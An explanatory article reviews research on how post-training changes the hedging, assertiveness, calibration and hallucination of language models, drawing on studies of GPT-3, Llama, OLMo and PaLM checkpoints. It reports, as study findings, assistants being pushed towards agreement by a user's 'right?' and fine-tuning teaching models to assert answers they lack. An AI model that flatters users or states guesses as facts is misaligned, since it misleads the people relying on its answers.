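# How post-training changes hedging and assertiveness in language models

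## What is hedging, and what does post-training do to a base model?

Hedging is the use of words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" to weaken commitment to a claim. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, hedge because they learn to write from text by people, who hedge too. How often a model hedges depends on its training. Developers first produce a base model, which only continues text, and then turn it into an assistant that answers questions. This second phase, called post-training, changes the content of the answers and their style, including how sure they sound.

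Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Côte d'Ivoire?" into a base model, and the model continues, "I think it's Yamoussoukro, but most of the embassies are still in Abidjan. Does anyone know when they moved it?" The assistant built from the same model answers, "The capital of Côte d'Ivoire is Yamoussoukro." Both name the right city. The base model's "I think" may accompany real uncertainty in its probabilities, or it may only be how people write on forums. We can't tell which from the sentence alone.

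The forum style has some basis in fact. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched a popular pretraining dataset and found that expressions of uncertainty tend to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tend to appear in the questions. Real base models also go further off topic than the invented one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Lambert adds that a base model asked for the capital of France might simply continue with more questions about capitals. Researchers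 who want to count a base model's hedges therefore need a prompt that gets it to answer, for instance one that puts "Q:" and "A:" around the question, and the choice of prompt can affect the count.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the token that actually came next, whether that token is part of a forum poster's "I think" or an encyclopedia's flat assertion.

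Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token objective but changes the text. Every example is now a prompt with a finished answer, and developers usually train the model to predict only the answer, not the prompt. SFT trains the model to reproduce the example answer token by token, including its tone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

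Developers next collect preference data by having raters compare several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single score and trained to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is for the whole answer, and the assistant has no example answer to copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, and trains the assistant to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

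Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check and rewards answers that pass it. The typical training material listed in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) consists of two collections of mathematics problems and a set of prompts with constraints that a program can test.

Developers do not always run the stages in this order. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, went through a large round of reinforcement learning before its main round of SFT. Lambert also describes some 2026 recipes that train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions, includes OLMo 2 (SFT, then DPO, then RLVR) and Apertus 1.5 (SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a last alignment stage). So "after RLHF" or "after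 DPO" can refer to quite different training histories in different models.

Researchers can measure the effect of a single training stage because a few developers publish the model as it stood after each one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released such checkpoints along with the training data. From one base model they built a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version for direct conversation. They also built an "RL-Zero" line by applying RLVR directly to the base model. A researcher can put the same question to every checkpoint and see after which stage a hedge like "I think" disappears. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such series for ChatGPT and Claude, so the stage-by-stage evidence comes mostly from open models, many of them far smaller.

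We can't assume in advance that post-training will remove phrases like "I think". Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes InstructGPT still made after its training.

### How sure an answer sounds

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "definitely" or "I'm certain", strengthens it. An answer with neither is a plain statement. Some papers call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners". Linguists have made finer distinctions since the 1970s. As Zhou and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper, "about" and "somewhat" make the content of a claim less precise, whereas "I think" and "I believe" lower the speaker's commitment to it. Work on language models mostly concerns commitment.

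Counts of these phrases depend on the list used. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" as hedges and "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly" as boosters. It discards a match if a negation appears in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. A list like this limits false matches but misses many phrases, including "I'm not sure" and "I am confident". Those were the most common hedge and booster that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected from chat models in *Relying on the Unreliable*, mostly after prompts that asked for a level of certainty. Their own list, which they built by reading the models' answers, has 105 hedges and 76 boosters. Raw hedge rates from papers with different lists are hardly comparable, although each list can still show a change between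 two versions of one model.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) defines assertiveness as how sure a text sounds to an outside observer, regardless of the model's internal scores. An experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues shows that readers place plain statements near the top of that scale, rather than halfway between hedges and boosters.

The team ran the experiment between September and November 2023. Twenty-five people in the United States each saw 106 trivia questions about the capitals of countries. The team chose questions obscure enough that participants would rarely know the answer. Each question came with the beginning of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", with the city left out. Participants had only this wording to help them decide whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on boosted openings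 89.4% of the time, on plain ones 86.3% and on hedged ones 9.5%.

The rates for single phrases show this more clearly. When an answer used "I'm sure it's", 88% of participants relied on it, barely more than when it had no marker at all. Only 64% relied on "I'm fairly certain it's", so an unmarked answer sounded surer than one marked "fairly certain". The rate fell to 44% for "I think it's" and 16% for "Maybe it's". Each of these figures rests on about 25 judgements, so one person changes it by four points, and the low average for hedges is partly due to doubled phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But the gap between plain and hedged answers is far too wide for either fact to explain.

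Zhou and colleagues also let new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the correct choice 97% of the time overall, so people can use hedges that carry information. Misplaced confidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging. A group that saw five wrong answers with boosters early on scored only 86% in the later rounds, where the wording was reliable again, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five needless hedges.

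The experiment is now dated. Its participants had known chat assistants for about a year, read only English, and had no real stake in questions such as the capital of Palau. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) has since studied the question in other languages. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to treat a plain statement as an assertive one. A model that drops its hedges will sound much surer to its readers, even if it never adds words like "definitely".

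### How sure the model is

Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer, whatever words it puts around it. Researchers measure it in two ways.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. For a one-word answer, the word's token probability is a natural measure of confidence. Longer answers are harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the total probability. In the 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues added up the probabilities of a correct answer's accepted variants and excluded questions with answers of several words.

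The other measure is agreement among repeated samples. A model that picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant from the opening example has answered "Yamoussoukro", and the researcher asks the question ten more times and gets Yamoussoukro seven times and Abidjan three times. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure agreement as one minus the share of samples that contradict the original answer, which here is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. They compare what the answers claim and ignore the phrasing, so "I think it's Yamoussoukro" counts as agreement. Ten samples give only a rough estimate (Yona and colleagues drew 20), because a model that names Yamoussoukro 70% of the time in the long run will often name it six or eight times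 in ten.

All ten of those answers could be plain statements. Seven readers would then see "The capital is Yamoussoukro", three would see "The capital is Abidjan", and none would see that the answers differed.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase, such as "90%" or "high", that a model gives when asked how sure it is. This answer is generated like any other text, and it may not agree with the token probabilities or the sampled answers.

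Confidence of any kind invites a comparison with the facts. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

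$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in that bin, and *n* is the total number of answers. The term acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(*B*ₘ) is the average confidence across all the bin's answers.

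Take 20 invented answers and two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything higher.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050 |
| Above 0.5 | 15 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 |

The ECE is 0.050 + 0.225 = 0.275, and a perfect score is zero. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so the total doesn't show that this model was underconfident in the low bin and much too confident in the high one. A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If this model had assigned the same 0.6 confidence to all 20 answers, 12 of which were right, its ECE would have been zero.

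Post-training can change a model's wording without changing its internal confidence, or the reverse, so the two need separate measurements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports markedly worse calibration in a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B than in its base and SFT versions. That calibration is based on how probability spreads over the meanings of answers, not on hedge words.

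### Three questions about hedges

The question of whether post-training makes a model "overconfident" can mean at least three things. The first is how often the model hedges, which can be measured by counting phrases. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, for example, report more boosters than hedges in RLHF-trained models and the reverse in base models. The second is whether the hedges match accuracy, so that hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. Testing this requires an answer key. The third is whether the hedges match the model's internal confidence, which is called faithful hedging. Testing this requires token probabilities or repeated samples, but no answer key. Yona and colleagues score faithful hedging from 0 to 1 and penalise needless hedges as well as missing ones.

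How often an assistant hedges doesn't show whether its hedges match its errors or its own uncertainty. Imagine three assistants that each answer 100 questions and hedge 30 of the answers. The first hedges at random, the second hedges exactly the answers that are wrong, and the third hedges exactly those on which its own samples disagree. Faithful hedging also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If all ten samples had named Abidjan, saying "The capital is Abidjan" without a hedge would have been faithful but false, and nothing in the samples would have shown that the answer needed a hedge.

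## Do assistants hedge less than the base models they are made from?

Assistants probably hedge less than their base models, but the evidence is thin and most of it comes from models that are now old. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 models from successive training stages. Hedges outnumbered boosters in the base and SFT models, but the reverse was true after RLHF. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that two Llama 3 assistants used hedging phrases nearly 30% less often than their base models, but used modal verbs such as "may" and "might" more often. The two teams also set different tasks and counted different words.

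### Why the comparison is hard

The solved examples used to prompt a base model to answer a trivia question, such as "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris", also affect how much it hedges. After four plain answers, the most likely continuation is another plain answer, so the model will seem to hardly hedge. If the examples came from a forum and read "A: pretty sure it's Paris", the same model would probably hedge a great deal.

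The chat format itself affects how much an assistant hedges. It uses markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers appear mainly in post-training data, next to answers in the assistant's style. If a researcher leaves them out and gives the base model and the assistant the same plain text, any difference in hedging comes from the training and not the format, but hardly any users talk to an assistant this way. Testing the assistant with and without the markers would show how much of the change depends on the format.

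Assistants also tend to write more. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| Model | Answers | Words per answer | Hedges in total | Hedges per answer | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 12 | 18 | 0.18 | 15 |
| Assistant | 100 | 150 | 60 | 0.60 | 4 |

The assistant hedges more than three times as often as the base model per answer, but about a quarter as often per word. Both rates are correct, but many of the assistant's 60 hedges may be in side remarks, as in "The capital is Yamoussoukro, though some embassies may still be in Abidjan." For a question with one answer, it makes more sense to check whether the model hedged that answer.

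Sampling settings change the count too. Most programs that run language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes each token's probability *p* before the program draws a token:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values make the most likely token more likely and the others less so. Suppose a base model sampled at *T* = 1 begins 30% of its answers with "I think" and the rest with a plain statement. If we treat the opening as a single choice between the two, a temperature of 0.3 cuts the hedged share to about 6%. A low temperature therefore exaggerates how much more often a model does common things than uncommon ones.

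Missing answers are harder to deal with. Base models wander off topic, and assistants sometimes decline to answer. A researcher can drop every question that either model failed to answer, which keeps the comparison paired. But if the assistant declined the hardest questions, its remaining answers will contain fewer hedges because those questions are gone, so the researcher also needs to count abstentions separately.

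The wording of the prompt can determine whether an effect appears. *Represented but misread*, which doesn't deal with hedges, made 18 comparisons between base and post-trained models and found six significant decreases in how well the models' answers separated different cases. Three of the six did not hold when the researchers changed the prompt. On summaries of textbooks, for instance, OLMo 2 went from a decrease of 0.32 to an increase of 0.18 when they paraphrased the question. A hedge count based on one wording could be just as sensitive to the prompt.

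A fair test would therefore compare one base model with the models trained from it, ideally with a checkpoint after each stage. It would give them all the same questions, in the same text and at the same temperature, and repeat the test with several wordings. Its list of hedges would need to suit both assistant and base model writing, since a list compiled from an assistant's polished answers will miss a base model's "iirc" and "idk". No study of hedging described here meets all of these conditions.

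### GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, asked how sure they are

Zhou and colleagues came closest to comparing models by training stage. They used three GPT-3 models from OpenAI, which they label base (davinci), SFT (text-davinci-002) and RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions Meta made from them by SFT and RLHF.

The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each with four options. A typical question asks how many bits are in a SHA-1 message digest. Of the team's 49 prompts, 24 asked the model to give its level of certainty, eight asked it to reason step by step, 16 asked for both, and one added no instruction to the question. The team set the temperature at 0.3, allowed up to 400 tokens, and used pattern matching to find hedges and boosters in the output.

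The prompt had a large effect on how often assistants used markers of certainty or uncertainty. In the paper's main experiment, the team put 284 questions to nine assistants with all 49 prompts, for 125,244 queries in total. When the prompt was just the question, only 5% of answers contained any marker. Step-by-step prompts raised this to 16%, and prompts that asked for a marker raised it to 65%. The comparison by stage also used prompts that asked for a marker, so it mainly shows which markers a model chooses when asked for one and is a poor guide to how often the model hedges unprompted.

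Zhou and colleagues report that models use more hedges than boosters before RLHF and more boosters than hedges after it. This reversal can happen even if hedging increases. For example, a base model might use hedges in 10% of its answers and boosters in 5%, while the assistant made from it uses hedges in 15% and boosters in 25%.

The instructions may also have increased the assistants' use of boosters. "Certainty level: high", with 1,110 matches, and "confidence level: high", with 766, were among the most common boosters in the chat models' output. Both phrases are direct responses to the prompt's instructions, and a base model is less likely to write them because it has not been trained to follow instructions. A base model may also keep writing after its answer, since the team set no stopping point before 400 tokens. Hedges in that extra text could then be counted.

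The SFT model provides the best evidence against this objection. If boosters came only from following instructions, an SFT model should produce them too, but Zhou and colleagues found more hedges than boosters in text-davinci-002. The argument for an RLHF effect therefore depends heavily on this one model and on their labeling it as SFT. If OpenAI had already used human ratings to train text-davinci-002, or had built the three models from different base models, the contrast would no longer isolate RLHF. The LLaMA-2 pairs can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because Meta used both to train the chat versions.

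The pattern matching was fairly careful. The team wrote search patterns, checked 100 random matches by hand, and repeated the process six times, until more than 90% of the matches were right. This is a good way to check for false matches, but it is weaker at detecting phrases the patterns missed. The team warns that other researchers may need to adapt the list for other kinds of text.

They also repeated the test at the highest temperature and still found more boosters than hedges, so the low setting doesn't explain the result. Their finding that raters and a reward model disfavoured hedges makes an RLHF effect more plausible. But only six of the nine assistants produced significantly more boosters than hedges. The smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, produced more hedges than boosters, so RLHF evidently doesn't guarantee the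 reversal. Every model in the comparison dates from 2023 or earlier.

### Llama 3, asked to continue a text

Reinhart and colleagues avoided the problem of getting a base model to answer by having it continue a text, which is the task it was trained for. They collected 12,000 English texts written by people and split roughly the first 1,000 words of each into two halves. Six models continued the first half for about 500 words, and the team compared the results with the human author's second half. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta calls the assistant versions Instruct. The base models received only the text. The assistants also received an instruction to continue it in the same style, tone and diction.

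The team did this twice, with texts from two different collections. They publish detailed rates for one collection, which contains academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They excluded a text if any of the six models refused to continue it or wrote fewer than 100 words, which left 8,290 texts. They counted 66 features of grammar and style that the linguist Douglas Biber defined to compare kinds of English. Five of these relate to how sure a text sounds. The table gives each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

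| Feature | Examples | 8B base | 8B Instruct | 70B base | 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "almost", "something like" | 89% | 62% | 92% | 67% |
| Downtoners | "barely", "nearly" | 68% | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Possibility modals | "may", "might", "could", "can" | 99% | 111% | 99% | 116% |
| Amplifiers | "absolutely", "extremely" | 85% | 40% | 85% | 45% |
| Emphatics | "really", "for sure" | 76% | 97% | 75% | 98% |

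The Instruct models used hedges 30% less often than their base models at the smaller size and 27% less often at the larger one. They also used amplifiers only about half as often, but used emphatics and possibility modals more often. Post-training therefore didn't simply make the models sound more sure, since fewer amplifiers and more possibility modals would normally make a text sound less sure.

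Biber's categories don't match the hedges and boosters that Zhou and colleagues counted. Most of his hedges, like "almost", concern how precise a statement is rather than how committed the speaker is to it, and they don't include "I think". His amplifiers mostly strengthen a description ("extremely cold") rather than the speaker's certainty. A different word list could even reverse the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* counts "may", "might" and "could" as hedges. By that count, the Llama 3 assistants might hedge more than their base models, unless the whole rise in modals comes from "can".

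Part of the change may have little to do with certainty. Reinhart and colleagues found that the assistants wrote in a dense style full of nouns, even when continuing fiction or a script. Such prose has less room for hedges like "something like" and amplifiers like "extremely", and academic writers often use modals like "may". A move towards formal writing would explain the fall in hedges and amplifiers and the rise in modals, but not why the assistants used words like "really" more often than the base models did.

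Small differences between a model and human authors are easier to judge when compared with the variation within human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measures a model's shift in style against the differences between two consecutive pieces of human text. A rough version of this comparison is possible with the Llama 3 study, which has two human halves of each text. Conjuncts, words such as "however", occurred 2.1 times per 1,000 tokens in one half and 2.3 times in the other, a difference of about a tenth. The base models also used about a tenth fewer hedges than the human authors, while the Instruct models used at least a third fewer.

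Overall, the base models stayed closer to human style. A simple classifier that added up the evidence from the 66 features could tell base-model text from human text about 76% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Instruct models and nearly 97% for the GPT-4o models (guessing would give 50%). But a more flexible classifier that could use combinations of features identified the base models' text about 93% of the time. Base models also get stuck repeating words. One text by the smaller Llama 3 base model contains the name "Deborah" 308 times, and a similar loop of "maybe" would distort the count of a rare hedge.

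The design is strong because both versions of a model continued the same texts and the results were similar at two model sizes. But words like "almost" in fiction are weak evidence of how sure a model is of a fact, such as the capital of Côte d'Ivoire. Meta's Instruct models had also completed all their post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of different stages.

### Following a marker through training

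The open model families of 2025 and 2026 would allow a better test, but there appears to be no count of hedges across the checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) show how one could be made in *Inherited, Not Invented*, which traces the word "wait" that reasoning models write before they check a step ("Wait, is that correct?"). Some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty treat the word as a sign of doubt, but it usually introduces a comment on the reasoning so far and doesn't weaken a claim in the final answer.

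They gave mathematics problems from one benchmark to successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and sampled several answers to each problem. They then counted every occurrence of the word, in any spelling, and divided the count by the number of tokens.

| Checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After the main pretraining phase | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 4.94 |
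| After RLVR applied directly to the base model | 12.68 |

Mid-training is a later, shorter phase of pretraining with a more selective mix of text, which for OLMo 3 included written-out reasoning. The last two rows show that reinforcement learning more than doubled the frequency of "wait", but the word came from mid-training. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that lacked the word. In 17 of them, "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, although the median gain in accuracy was 43 percentage points.

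The finished base model may be a misleading starting point for studying hedges, because developers now put a good deal of reasoning text and other curated material into pretraining. A phrase such as "I think" could therefore become rarer before post-training begins. Checkpoints from within pretraining would show this change, but not chance differences between training runs, since OLMo 3's developers ran each stage only once.

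Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in half-finished solutions and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word more often after an error than after a correct step. A count of hedges would need a similar check.

### What depends on the prompt, the genre and the developer

In both the GPT-3 and Llama 3 results, post-training changes the mix of markers and seems to make hedging phrases less common. The results for boosters differ. Zhou and colleagues found more boosters than hedges after RLHF, while amplifiers fell by half in Llama 3. The prompts may explain much of this difference. Assistants often said "I am confident" when Zhou and colleagues asked for a marker, but nearly always gave a plain statement when asked only the question. In everyday use, post-training therefore most likely produces answers with no marker, which readers take as sure. This is an inference,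 because neither team measured how often base models hedge on ordinary questions.

The OLMo 3 results show how strongly a prompt can affect a count. On school mathematics problems, the base model wrote "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens, and the version after reinforcement learning wrote it 17.10 times. On another benchmark, whose official prompt begins with solved examples, the rates were 0.03 and 0.22. The questions also differed, so the examples may not be the only cause of the lower rates.

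A 2024 study by Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura, included in Reinhart's reading list *llm style*, compared essays by learners of English with essays that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote on the same topic. The students used more modal verbs and more markers of certainty and uncertainty. In the Llama 3 study, the assistants used more possibility modals than people did. This difference could come from the model, the genre or the human writers, since all three differ between the studies. Neither result can replace a comparison with a base model, because an assistant may hedge less than students do and still hedge more than the model it came from.

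Assistants from different developers can differ in how often they use downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", even when they are released within a few months of each other. Both GPT-4o models used downtoners more often than the human authors did, while all four Llama 3 models used them less often. OpenAI has not released a base model for GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether post-training added the downtoners or the base model already used them.

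Some effects of post-training appear in several open model families. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether models react differently to a confident user and a tentative one, using checkpoints of OLMo 3, OLMo 3.1, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 3.5. It detected no difference in any of the base models, but found differences of 10 to 28 points in all four finished assistants. The test concerned hedges in the user's message, not in the model's answer, but the result makes it less likely that post-training's effects on hedging are specific to one recipe.

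In the same tests, ending a question with "right?" pushed some of the open checkpoints towards agreement. No training stage made any of them resist it, though recent frontier models do. *Not X, but When* (2026) found a similar divide in Mandarin when it counted a stock "not X, but Y" construction in 12 base, SFT and DPO checkpoints from five open families and in a set of commercial models. The commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with about 0.9 times in human texts and fewer than 0.5 in ten of the 12 open checkpoints. The open checkpoints alone would have suggested that models use the construction less than people do.

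## What does supervised fine-tuning teach a model about sounding sure?

A base model usually first learns to write like an assistant during SFT, so a change in hedging could start here. The model learns to copy the tone of the example answers, but their writers chose words like "I think" based on their own knowledge. A contractor who has just looked up the capital of Côte d'Ivoire will write "The capital is Yamoussoukro", whether or not the model could have answered the question.

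In an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described how fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to report what it knows. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has no record of that film, it learns to answer without knowing.

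Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* ("behavior cloning" is another term for training by imitation). Let *x* be the answer and *h* whatever the writer knew that the model doesn't. A model that predicts the writer's text as well as it can will assign the answer this probability:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *P*(*h*) is the model's estimate of the probability that the writer knew *h*, and *P*(*x* | *h*) is the probability that a writer who knew *h* would write *x*. Sampling from *P*(*x*) is equivalent to guessing an *h* and then writing as someone who knew it would. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Yamoussoukro being the capital of Côte d'Ivoire and 0.3 to Abidjan, and the writers always looked up the answer and never hedged. A perfect imitator would say "The capital is Yamoussoukro" 70% of the time and "The capital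 is Abidjan" 30% of the time, never hedging. If the writers had hedged 10% of such answers, the model would also hedge about 10% of the time, regardless of how much it knew.

What an example teaches therefore depends on both its wording and the model's knowledge. In the table, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer.

| Does the model know the capital? | Example answer | What imitation teaches |
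|---|---|---|
| Yes | "The capital is Yamoussoukro." | To state what it knows |
| Yes | "I think it's Yamoussoukro, but I'm not sure." | To express needless doubt |
| No | "The capital is Yamoussoukro." | To assert an answer it doesn't have |
| No | "I think it's Yamoussoukro, but I'm not sure." | To hedge when it is guessing |

The person writing a fine-tuning example can't see whether the model has already learned the fact in question. A hedge helps if it hasn't and does harm if it has, so hedged examples are useful only to the extent that writers are unsure of the same facts the model lacks. There is probably some overlap, since an obscure fact that a writer is unsure of is often one the model hasn't learned either.

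Goldberg (2023), restating Schulman's argument at greater length, points out that a model might just memorise an unfamiliar answer, which does little harm. The harm is greater if the model generalises from many such examples and learns to make things up. He concludes that developers can't teach truthful answers by SFT alone, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. This conclusion is too strong, since developers can test the base model on a question before they write the example.

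### Where the "I don't know" goes

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) experimented with Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three versions of the model, which differed only in the example answers used for training, and tested them on new questions.

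| Example answers | Result as the new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed regardless of familiarity | No increase in "I don't know" |

The last two versions were trained on equally many expressions of doubt, but only one learned to use "I don't know" when it lacked the answer. In that version's training data, the "I don't know" answers matched the base model's own gaps. Human writers' doubts would presumably match those gaps less closely than that version's data did, but more closely than the other's.

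To explain the pattern, Kang and colleagues argue that when the base model has no useful association between a question and its answer, training can still reduce the error by teaching the model what answers to such unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The model learns a "blind guess", a distribution of answers that doesn't depend on the question. They tested this on MMLU's multiple-choice questions by training on unfamiliar questions whose correct options were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four options, the probabilities moved towards an even split among the four.

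If the same holds for wording, a model fine-tuned only on unhedged answers to unfamiliar questions will default to a plausible, unhedged answer. Kang and colleagues didn't test this directly. Their models gave either a short answer or "I don't know", so the experiment shows that SFT can teach a model to abstain, but not whether it can teach finer distinctions, such as between "probably" and "possibly".

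Schulman and Goldberg both recommend reinforcement learning as the remedy. Kang and colleagues found that it helps only with a suitable reward. When a right answer scored 2 points and both a wrong answer and an abstention scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could not score lower than an abstention. When abstaining scored 0 instead, the model increasingly abstained. With that reward, a guess scores better than abstaining on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right, because 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.

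### Does learning new facts damage old ones?

A stronger version of the argument is that training on facts the model lacks also makes it hallucinate, or give false answers as if they were true, on questions it could have answered. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the model with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt, one at temperature zero and 16 at a higher setting. They labelled 36% of the questions "Unknown" because none of the 170 answers was right, and 24% "HighlyKnown" because all ten temperature-zero answers were right.

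The team then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. It learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. If the team stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped.

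| Training set | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Half Known, half Unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

With the all-Unknown set, even accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to the results from all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

*K* and *U* are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the language model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. The regression explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning Unknown answers also reduced accuracy on types of question that were absent from the training set. For example, training on where places are could reduce accuracy on who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without the relevant knowledge.

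They also replaced the Unknown answers in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all the questions right, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything. The share it got wrong fell much further, from 57% to about 22%. So the model learned to decline many questions it would have got wrong, but also some it would have got right. More training did little harm this time, as accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

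A 2026 follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues), suggests another reason for the lost accuracy. Zorik Gekhman, the first author of the 2024 paper, wrote it with a different team. They found that accuracy fell by about 15 points in newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

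The model learned both kinds of facts completely. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts about random identifiers never reduced it by more than four. If the model had just learned to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model may also place Milan there. Names that mixed real fragments with random ones caused an intermediate drop in accuracy, which fits this explanation.

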